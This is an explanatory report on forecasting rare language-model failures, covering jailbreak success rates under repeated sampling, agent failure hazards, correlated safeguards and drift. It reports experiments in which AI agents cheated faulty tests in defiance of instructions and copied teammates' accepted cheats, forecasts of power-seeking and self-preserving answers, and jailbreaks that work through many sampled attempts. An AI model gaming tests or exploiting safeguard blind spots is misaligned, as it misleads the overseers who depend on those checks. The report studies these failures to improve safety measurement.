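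Pass/fail scoring gives two refused prompts the same result, even if one had a 1 in 50 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other 1 in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance for each test prompt and extrapolates from the highest values to the much larger number of prompts a model receives after release. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tried the method on Anthropic's models.

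### Elicitation probabilities

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a response to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, so Q(100) is the 99th percentile and Q(100,000) is the 99.999th.

Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast three risks. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n deployed queries, and their forecast of it is simply Q(n). The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5. If Q(n) equals the threshold, this share is 1/n. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

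Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For n queries drawn independently at random, the probability of at least one failure averages 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the average failure probability over all queries. When most of p comes from queries too rare to appear in the test, p is hard to estimate, and the estimate depends on the shape of the tail.

### Extending the line

The method first converts each elicitation probability to a score, using natural logarithms:

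ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a trend in the scores can never produce a probability above 1. Let S be the share of queries that score higher than ψ. For the ten highest test scores, the method fits a straight line

log S = aψ + b

in which a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set S = 1/n, so that log S = −log n. Then

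ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The original paper has log n − b in this formula, which doesn't follow from the paper's previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

Suppose the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the 1-in-1,000 query has a probability of 0.01. Their scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so a is about −5.68 and b about −15.58. Between the two queries, −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, −log p falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in n.

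| One query in | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 |

The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is therefore about 0.13, and about one query in 47 million should have an elicitation probability above 0.5. With the wrong sign, the formula would give 0.99 for 100,000 queries, and 0.97 for the 1-in-100 query whose probability is 0.001. The wrong sign is almost certainly a misprint, since forecasts made with it would have been absurd.

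The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel, log S is nearly linear at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel because of an analogy with training, where a language model's error falls as a power law as computation increases. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This analogy makes the assumption plausible but falls well short of proving it.

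Even when the maximum of many draws approaches a Gumbel distribution, the tail may not stay straight enough to extrapolate far. The normal distribution meets this condition, but its tail bends. Its 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 values are 2.33 and 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. A straight line through them predicts 4.62 for the 1-in-100,000 value, but the true value is 4.26. This forecast is too high, which is the safer mistake, but with a heavy enough tail it would be too low.

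### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both were to respond with one particular harmful sentence. They calculated this from the models' word probabilities without sampling any responses, which made it practical to use so many queries. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

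The log-normal baseline used for comparison fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten.

| Forecast | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports a higher figure: 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. All these forecasts share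 the same 19 substances and four models, so they are grouped data. If the 76 combinations of substance and model are independent, the 86% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, against 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would do so about half the time. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the upward bias partly to the probabilities the method assigns to the top scores. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a 1-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the line climbs too fast. If the tail is straight and the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast matches the worst query expected from 4.6 times as many queries as the model will receive. This overestimate is a useful safety margin only if the tail is straight.

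The probability of one exact sentence also doesn't count other wordings that give the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 responses per query and counting any response that contained a key term. Their worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of about 3 when they assumed that the worst deployed query would be no worse than the worst test query. These results are encouraging, although the deployment sets had at most 10,000 queries.

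The team also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers would most need a forecast when no test prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5. In those cases, the average error was 0.14 for the team's forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

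### Kinds of query that the test missed

The method drops the assumption that all queries are equally risky, but it still requires test and deployment queries to be independent draws from the same distribution. The misuse experiments met this requirement by construction, because the same instructions generated both sets. The results are good evidence about how straight the tail was, but they don't show whether a developer's test set resembles what real users will send.

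Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks. They suggest building test sets from earlier usage or a small beta test, then updating the forecast during deployment. They warn that attackers may adapt, that the fitted line depends on only ten scores, and that a test set may not reach the extreme tail. Their deployment sets were less than a thousand times larger than their test sets, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean generating billions of queries. They argue that forecasts at that scale need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is three times as far on that plot as going from 1,000 to 100,000, and a new kind of query could appear at any point in between.

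Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison may also illustrate a weakness of the method. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and this layer is hard to detect from readings taken well above it.

Suppose one query in 10,000 in the worked example uses a trick that succeeds 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query. If it contains none, the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 0.13. But those 100,000 queries would include about ten that use the trick, so the true worst-query risk would be 0.9.

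Schwarzer and Niekum looked for errors of this sort on about 86,000 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models, forecasts from 44 test prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the median underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend by model size.

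Forty-four prompts is a smaller test than any in the original experiments, and choosing the worst deployment size for each model makes the numbers look worse. But larger tests didn't reliably fix the problem. In a related analysis of one small model, with a deployment ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. So a developer can't assume that forecasts will tend to be too high, as they did in the original misuse tests.

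If the risk of common queries is unrelated to the risk of rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can work. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model until the tail of its risk distribution fits the line used for forecasting. In a game where a small model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts left the models answering ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered normally. They only tested the fine-tuned models on new prompts of the kinds used in training, so it's unclear whether this would improve forecasts for a trick that nobody has anticipated.

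### Measuring each query's risk directly

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address a different weakness, the use of one fixed sentence to represent all harmful answers. They sample responses from a copy of the model altered to fail more often, then reweight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. With about 500 responses, they can estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they used it on five small open models.

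One study found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly affect the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. Another model reworded each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but for the worst of its 25 rewordings it was 28%. A test set with one wording per request could easily miss the wordings most likely to get a harmful answer.

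They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to accurately forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70%. This is a much easier task than the one developers face, because the larger set is only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one and the random split put rewordings of almost every request in both. The result supports forecasting from some wordings of a request to others, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of requests.

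### Success rates over different numbers of attempts

The same study shows that the number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they generated one response per request, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

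The ranking of two models by failure rate can reverse as the number of attempts per prompt grows. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt, while model B has a 50% chance on a tenth of prompts and never fails on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, A fails on 2% of prompts and B on 5%. With 100 attempts, A fails at least once on 87% of prompts and B on 10%. Nobody could predict the reversal from the single-attempt rates alone, because it depends on how risk varies between prompts.

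Published comparisons often ignore this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study in which one jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%. The 89% came from picking the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% from a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful response has a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 392 tries. They liken the study's comparison to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

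The winning jailbreak varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses words. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 and found that the single-response success rate stayed at around 20% under nearly all settings. More randomness mainly gave a small chance of a harmful response to some prompts that previously had practically none, and that small chance adds up over 49 attempts.

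They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model, also over about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that much of the apparent power of some jailbreaks comes from trying many times.

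Converting a success rate from one number of attempts to another requires a model of how risk varies between prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models each prompt's success probability with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.1 and 0.9, the average probability is 10%, but most prompts are close to zero, and the expected success rate over 100 attempts is 41%. If every prompt had a 10% chance per attempt, it would be more than 99.99%. As with the straight line, the forecast for many attempts depends heavily on the prompts with the lowest risks, which a short test measures least accurately.

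More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, then 39% of prompts that never produce a harmful response will still be flagged at least once in 50 attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

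Judge errors especially distort estimates of rare failures. If a query has a true elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless responses, about 99% of the flagged responses will be false alarms. Sampling more responses would then mostly give a more precise estimate of the judge's error rate.

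## Failures that cause one another or share a cause

Repeated or similar prompts make trials dependent, but testers can reduce this dependence by writing more varied prompts. They have less control over dependence that arises when AI systems are in use. An agent's early mistake can lead to later ones, agents can copy each other's mistakes, and one weakness can cause several safeguards to fail at once.

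### Mistakes within one run

An agent that works for hours has many chances to fail, so a single run resembles a series of trials. The simplest model of such a run has a constant hazard: among runs that haven't failed yet, the chance of failing in the next minute is always the same. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied this model to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The chance of completing a task is

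S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a human would need for the task, and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

If a task consists of equal steps that must all succeed, and each step fails independently with the same probability, the chance of completing the task falls exponentially with the number of steps. Ord found that this exponential curve fitted data from METR, an independent evaluator of AI agents, roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter.

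METR calls h the 50% time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. With a constant hazard, a 27-hour horizon means a 2.5% chance of failure per hour of human work. The agent would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to 27 × log₂(1/0.99) = 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes.

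Earlier measurements don't quite fit a constant hazard. The formula implies that the horizon for 80% success is 3.1 times shorter than the horizon for 50%, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that it was four to six times shorter. In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant-hazard model, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

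S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. The table shows what the two models imply for an agent with a 27-hour horizon.

| Success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
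| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 20% | 63 hours | 110 hours |

A falling hazard makes the agent better at very long tasks but worse at short ones, because more of its failures come early. The 99% row is very uncertain, because METR didn't have enough data in 2025 to measure horizons confidently even at 95% success. In an example Ord gives, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's, although the two curves fit the data about equally well. The 23-minute figure therefore follows from assuming independence, and it may well be too optimistic.

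### Does the hazard really fall?

Other evidence suggests that mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models the plan and the knowledge needed for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when their context included their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, though letting models reason before answering reduced it.

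Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step until it makes one, and a 5% chance at each step after that. Over 100 steps, 37% of runs contain no mistakes, the same as if mistakes were independent at 1% per step, because the higher rate applies only after the first mistake. But the average number of mistakes per run is 2.5 instead of 1, and runs with at least one mistake contain 3.9 on average. A tester who knew only the average rate of 2.5% per step and assumed independence would predict that only 8% of runs are free of mistakes, and would underestimate the number of mistakes in the other runs.

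If the first mistake always ends the task, this effect can't change the success rate. It matters when the agent can continue after a mistake, because uncorrected mistakes may then build up and raise the hazard of a fatal one as the run goes on.

That is consistent with the Weibull fit, because the fit doesn't show how the hazard changes within a task. If an agent had a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest, it would succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks and 56% of two-hour tasks. A single constant hazard fitted to the one-hour result would predict 51% for the two-hour tasks, so the hazard would appear to fall even though it was constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

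Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that when the slope parameter β of METR's curve is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards and a mixture of tasks with rising hazards can each reproduce the curve exactly. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two mixtures, because their curves would still be identical.

Running each task more than once helps. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a two-hour task as to succeed in two separate runs of a one-hour task that is equally hard per hour. The agent is less likely to complete the two-hour task if the hazard rises, because the second hour is then riskier than the first, and more likely to complete it if the hazard falls.

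Zhao made this comparison using METR's public data, which come in two overlapping releases of 170 and 228 tasks. No model showed statistically significant evidence of a falling hazard in the main analyses. For each of the five strongest models in the older release, pairs of runs started at different times gave significant evidence against a constant or falling average hazard. In the newer release, the same was true of three of the five strong models with suitable data. But when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, none of the ten strong models in that release gave a significant result.

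The evidence for rising hazards is suggestive at best. It assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task, but METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. Long tasks may be harder per hour for AI agents than for humans. Runs that share a server fault would also tend to succeed or fail together, which looks like a rising hazard in this analysis. Comparing runs from different batches removes the effect of a fault only if the fault is confined to one batch. Even so, a developer who cites the Weibull fit as evidence that agents become safer as they work is relying on a pattern that a mixture of tasks could also produce.

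### Agents that copy one another

Teams of AI agents often share files and messages, so one agent's failure can change what the others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six frontier models. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of them ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

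Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it got its program past the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could open a record of code their teammates had submitted. In most of the experiments, the record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

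When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without the sentence. The sentence was a common cause because it raised the failure probability of every agent that read it.

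Copying had a larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid gave three OpenAI models planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
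| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It may behave differently in other settings. Vaid mentions a study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates much more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These results make it risky to predict a team's behaviour from tests of single agents. If 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating and act independently, 1.1 of them cheat on average, and the chance that at least half do is about 4 in a million. If they instead see each other's work after the first round, about 69% of teams will have at least one cheating agent to copy. If 94% of agents in those teams and 4% in the others cheat in the next round, the overall cheating rate rises from 7% to 66%. The inputs come from different experiments, so this is only a rough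 illustration.

The expected number of failures is still Np, but copying changes p. Multiplying the solo failure rate by the number of agents would therefore give the wrong average and the wrong spread. Vaid recommends that developers test each agent while it can see other agents' graded work.

In one experiment, cheating spread even though it was detected. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or they may learn a working method from any cheat, accepted or not. Both probably contribute, because agents copied rejected cheats fairly often but accepted ones much more often.

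The effect seems to depend mainly on what an agent has in its context. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record for one problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. When the first record was also empty, 32% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. Restarting agents between tasks could therefore remove much, though perhaps not all, of this dependence.

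Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Copying explains only part of the gap between 44% and 2%. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even though the agent had no cheat to copy. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of copying because they changed only what the agent saw. On the second problem given to the networks, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions. Because the networks were given only two problems, the effective sample size for estimating how far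 cheating would spread on a new problem is closer to two than to the thousands of agents.

### Two safeguards with the same blind spot

Failures can also be linked when no system observes another. Suppose a developer puts two filters in front of a model, and each misses 1% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 of the requests, or 1 in 10,000. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both filters miss a request is

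P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109, or about 11 in 10,000. The table compares this with two better filters that each miss 0.1%.

| Correlation | Each misses 1%: joint misses per 10,000 | Each misses 0.1%: joint misses per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 101 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

Assuming independence is more misleading when the filters are better. At a correlation of 0.1, the assumption understates the joint miss rate by a factor of 11 for the weaker pair of filters and 101 for the stronger pair.

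A small shared weakness is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose both filters always miss requests written in a certain rare language, which make up 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. Each filter misses about 0.9% of all other harmful requests, independently. Each then misses 1% overall, and about 11 in 10,000 get past both. Nearly all of these joint misses are in the rare language.

Shared difficulty has the same effect even without such an obvious gap. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software in the 1980s to AI systems that write code and check it. Let b(x) be the chance that the writer makes a particular kind of error on task x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. Even if the two are independent on any given task, the chance that an error escapes is

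P(escape) = E[b(x)] × E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x))

where E is an average over tasks. The covariance is positive if the tasks that are hard for the writer also tend to be hard for the checker. This is the mechanism that correlates repeats of one prompt, with two systems in place of two runs.

Ghanem argues that AI systems trained on similar data have more of these difficult cases in common than human teams do, even if different companies built them. Verification standards usually treat a separate organisation as a sign of independence, but two organisations may license the same model. Ghanem hypothesises that AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together, and says that nobody has measured this directly across all three roles. Ghanem cites some supporting evidence for pairs of systems from Goel and colleagues, who found that different models' errors become more correlated as the models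 become more capable.

Testing the safeguards separately can't rule this out. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note that researchers had found no simple upper limit on the correlation between the failures of two pieces of software, so the pair has to be assessed as a whole. They consider a protection system that fails only if both of its software channels fail. One channel is known to fail on 1 in 1,000 demands and the other on 1 in 2,000, so independence would give a joint failure rate of 1 in 2 million.

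In one of their examples, every joint failure rate from zero to 1 in 2,000 is equally plausible before testing. In 10,000 test demands, one channel fails 10 times and the other 5 times, but they never fail together. After the test, there is still a 5% chance that the joint failure rate is above 0.00018, which is 360 times the rate expected if the channels failed independently. If the testers had recorded only failures of the whole system, the corresponding rate would be 0.000286, so keeping separate records for each channel helps only a little.

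Littlewood and colleagues' prior led them to expect 2.5 joint failures, so they read the absence of any as a sign of negative correlation. But independent channels with 10 and 5 failures in 10,000 demands would have only 0.005 joint failures on average, and even channels with a correlation of 0.1 would have none about half the time. Observing no joint failures is therefore weak evidence about how the two channels' failures are related.

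### Programs written separately

Engineers have been testing whether separately written programs fail independently since the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and the system uses the majority's output. If the programs fail independently, the chance that most of them fail on the same input falls quickly as more programs are added.

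In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic test of whether programs written independently also fail independently. They used 27 programs written to one specification by programmers who worked separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Different programmers had misread the specification in similar ways, chosen similar designs and made similar errors of reasoning.

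AI makes extra versions of a program much cheaper, so the question of whether versions fail independently has come up again. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by twelve language models for 224 contest-style problems, using five programming languages and three kinds of prompt. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the same T tests, and their failures fall at random, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. Two programs that each fail 10 of 50 tests should therefore share about 2 failures, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Sharing 8 would be more than five standard deviations above the average.

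Programs written by different models failed on the same tests much more often than this baseline predicts, and the overlap was even greater among programs written by the same model. Some of the overlap arises because certain tests are harder for every program, so a shared failure doesn't always mean a shared bug. The team analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately to reduce the effect of test difficulty. They also read the code and found that even programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

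They then simulated majority votes, counting a vote as successful only if the majority passed every test for a problem. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs failed independently, which implies that reliability would then have been about 0.95. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of the possible gain, and votes among programs written by the same model achieved less than 30%.

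Even these percentages may make voting look better than it is. The baseline takes the number of tests that each program actually failed on a problem and spreads those failures at random over the tests, so it preserves any tendency of the programs to be faulty on the same hard problems. If every program instead had a 12% chance of being faulty on any problem, independently of the others, at least three of five would be faulty only 1.4% of the time, and voting would succeed on at least 98.6% of problems. The observed gain of 3 percentage points is less than a third of the gain that this stronger independence would give.

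The numbers also depend on which problems the team used. The team left out problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, because these show little about how failures overlap. Current models may well be more reliable than 0.88 on such problems. But higher reliability wouldn't make the remaining failures independent, and having fewer failures would make them harder to study.

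### Weaknesses shared by alignment techniques

Developers also hope that several imperfect methods of training and controlling a model will together make it safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines which of seven general conditions could make each of seven such methods fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to share their developers' goals, and training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

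Three techniques have nearly the same weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They all start from the same kind of pretrained model, and all rely on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. The paper marks human feedback as vulnerable to five of the seven conditions and each of the other two as vulnerable to six. A company that used all three would have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide.

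Two of the seven techniques, AI debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In AI debate, models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering reads and changes a model's internal activity, which should be less sensitive to collusion between models. The paper suggests that together they could prevent almost all of the listed failures, but both remain vulnerable to dangerous generalisation from training.

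The argument is theoretical, and the paper contains no measured correlations. Its classifications are uncertain. For example, its table marks iterated amplification, in which a human divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but its text describes both as possible problems. Counting shared weaknesses doesn't give a correlation, because the correlation depends on how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under that condition.

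Suppose two techniques each fail 10% of the time, always fail together under one shared condition, and otherwise fail independently. If that condition has a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that both fail is 5.3%, compared with 1% if their failures were fully independent. If it has a 0.1% chance, the chance that both fail is 1.08%. Readers therefore can't tell from a table of shared weaknesses whether an entry is serious or trivial unless the table also gives the probability of the condition.

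A rare shared cause matters much more as developers add layers. In the paper's example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, so if their failures were independent, all ten would fail together one time in ten billion. If a condition with a 0.1% probability defeats all ten, the total failure rate is at least one in a thousand, which is ten million times higher. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would hardly change that rate. The paper's main concern is therefore reasonable even without measured correlations, because risk can be extremely low only if shared causes are extremely rare.

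### How much a second safeguard still helps

Correlated safeguards can still be well worth having. The two filters that each miss 1% with a correlation of 0.1 miss 0.109% together, so adding the second cuts the miss rate by a factor of about nine. If their misses were independent, the factor would be 100. At this correlation, adding a second filter that is as accurate as the first can never cut misses by more than a factor of ten, however accurate both are.

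Software engineers made a similar reply to Knight and Leveson. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Les Hatton found in a partial replication that failures weren't independent, but later showed that using several versions can still improve reliability enough to be useful. In Nogueira and colleagues' votes, the gain from 0.88 to 0.91 removed about a quarter of failures. That could be worthwhile when another program costs a few cents, but it is far too little for a flight computer. Nogueira and colleagues also found that the choice of models affected the benefit much more than the choice of programming language or prompt.

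Safeguards that are deliberately made different can sometimes fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose half of harmful requests are in code and half are in ordinary prose. One filter misses 2% of the requests in code and none in prose, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 1% overall, but they never miss the same request. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that this is possible in principle. Ghanem recommends combining language models with conventional code analysers and formal proofs, which have different weaknesses, although none of these would catch a mistake in the specification.

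Diversity can also limit copying. When one of six teammates in Vaid's experiments had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But after a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% cheated despite a warning, so the warning has to come early. A team that includes models less inclined to copy might produce these warnings without planning, but Vaid didn't test mixed teams.

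A developer choosing a second safeguard should therefore consider correlation as well as accuracy. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, and their misses have a correlation of 0.1. Both filters will then miss about 11 of every 10,000 harmful requests. A second filter whose misses were independent of the first's could miss nearly 11% of harmful requests and still let no more through the pair.

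## Changes in users, inputs and systems after testing

A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests in a test might miss 4% of them six months later, even if the filter hasn't changed. Statisticians call a difference in inputs or conditions between testing and real use a distribution shift, or drift if it develops over time. The failure probability p can change in this way even when uses are independent of one another.

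Four things commonly change after a test: the mix of inputs, the chance that the model fails on a given input, the software around the model, and what users know about getting the results they want. Nobody can tell from a single failure rate which of these has changed.

### The mix of inputs

Suppose the inputs fall into K types. Let w_k be the share of inputs that belong to type k, and p_k the failure probability for that type. The overall risk per use is

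R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

A chatbot might fail on 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs and 1 in 100 hostile ones. If 1% of inputs are hostile, the risk of failure per input is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.00011. If the hostile share rises to 5%, the same model's risk is 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.00051, which is 4.6 times higher.

The hostile share can rise without any new attackers. If about four fifths of ordinary use moves to a competitor and the hostile users stay, the share rises from 1% to 5%. The failure rate is then 4.6 times higher, but the number of failures falls slightly, so it matters whether a risk estimate refers to a rate or a count.

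Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, calls a change in the weights w_k covariate shift if the p_k stay the same, and calls a change in the p_k concept drift. It also defines label shift, in which outcomes become more or less common but each outcome still goes with the same kinds of input. For example, a disease that spreads without changing its symptoms would cause label shift for a diagnostic system.

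### Reweighting an old test

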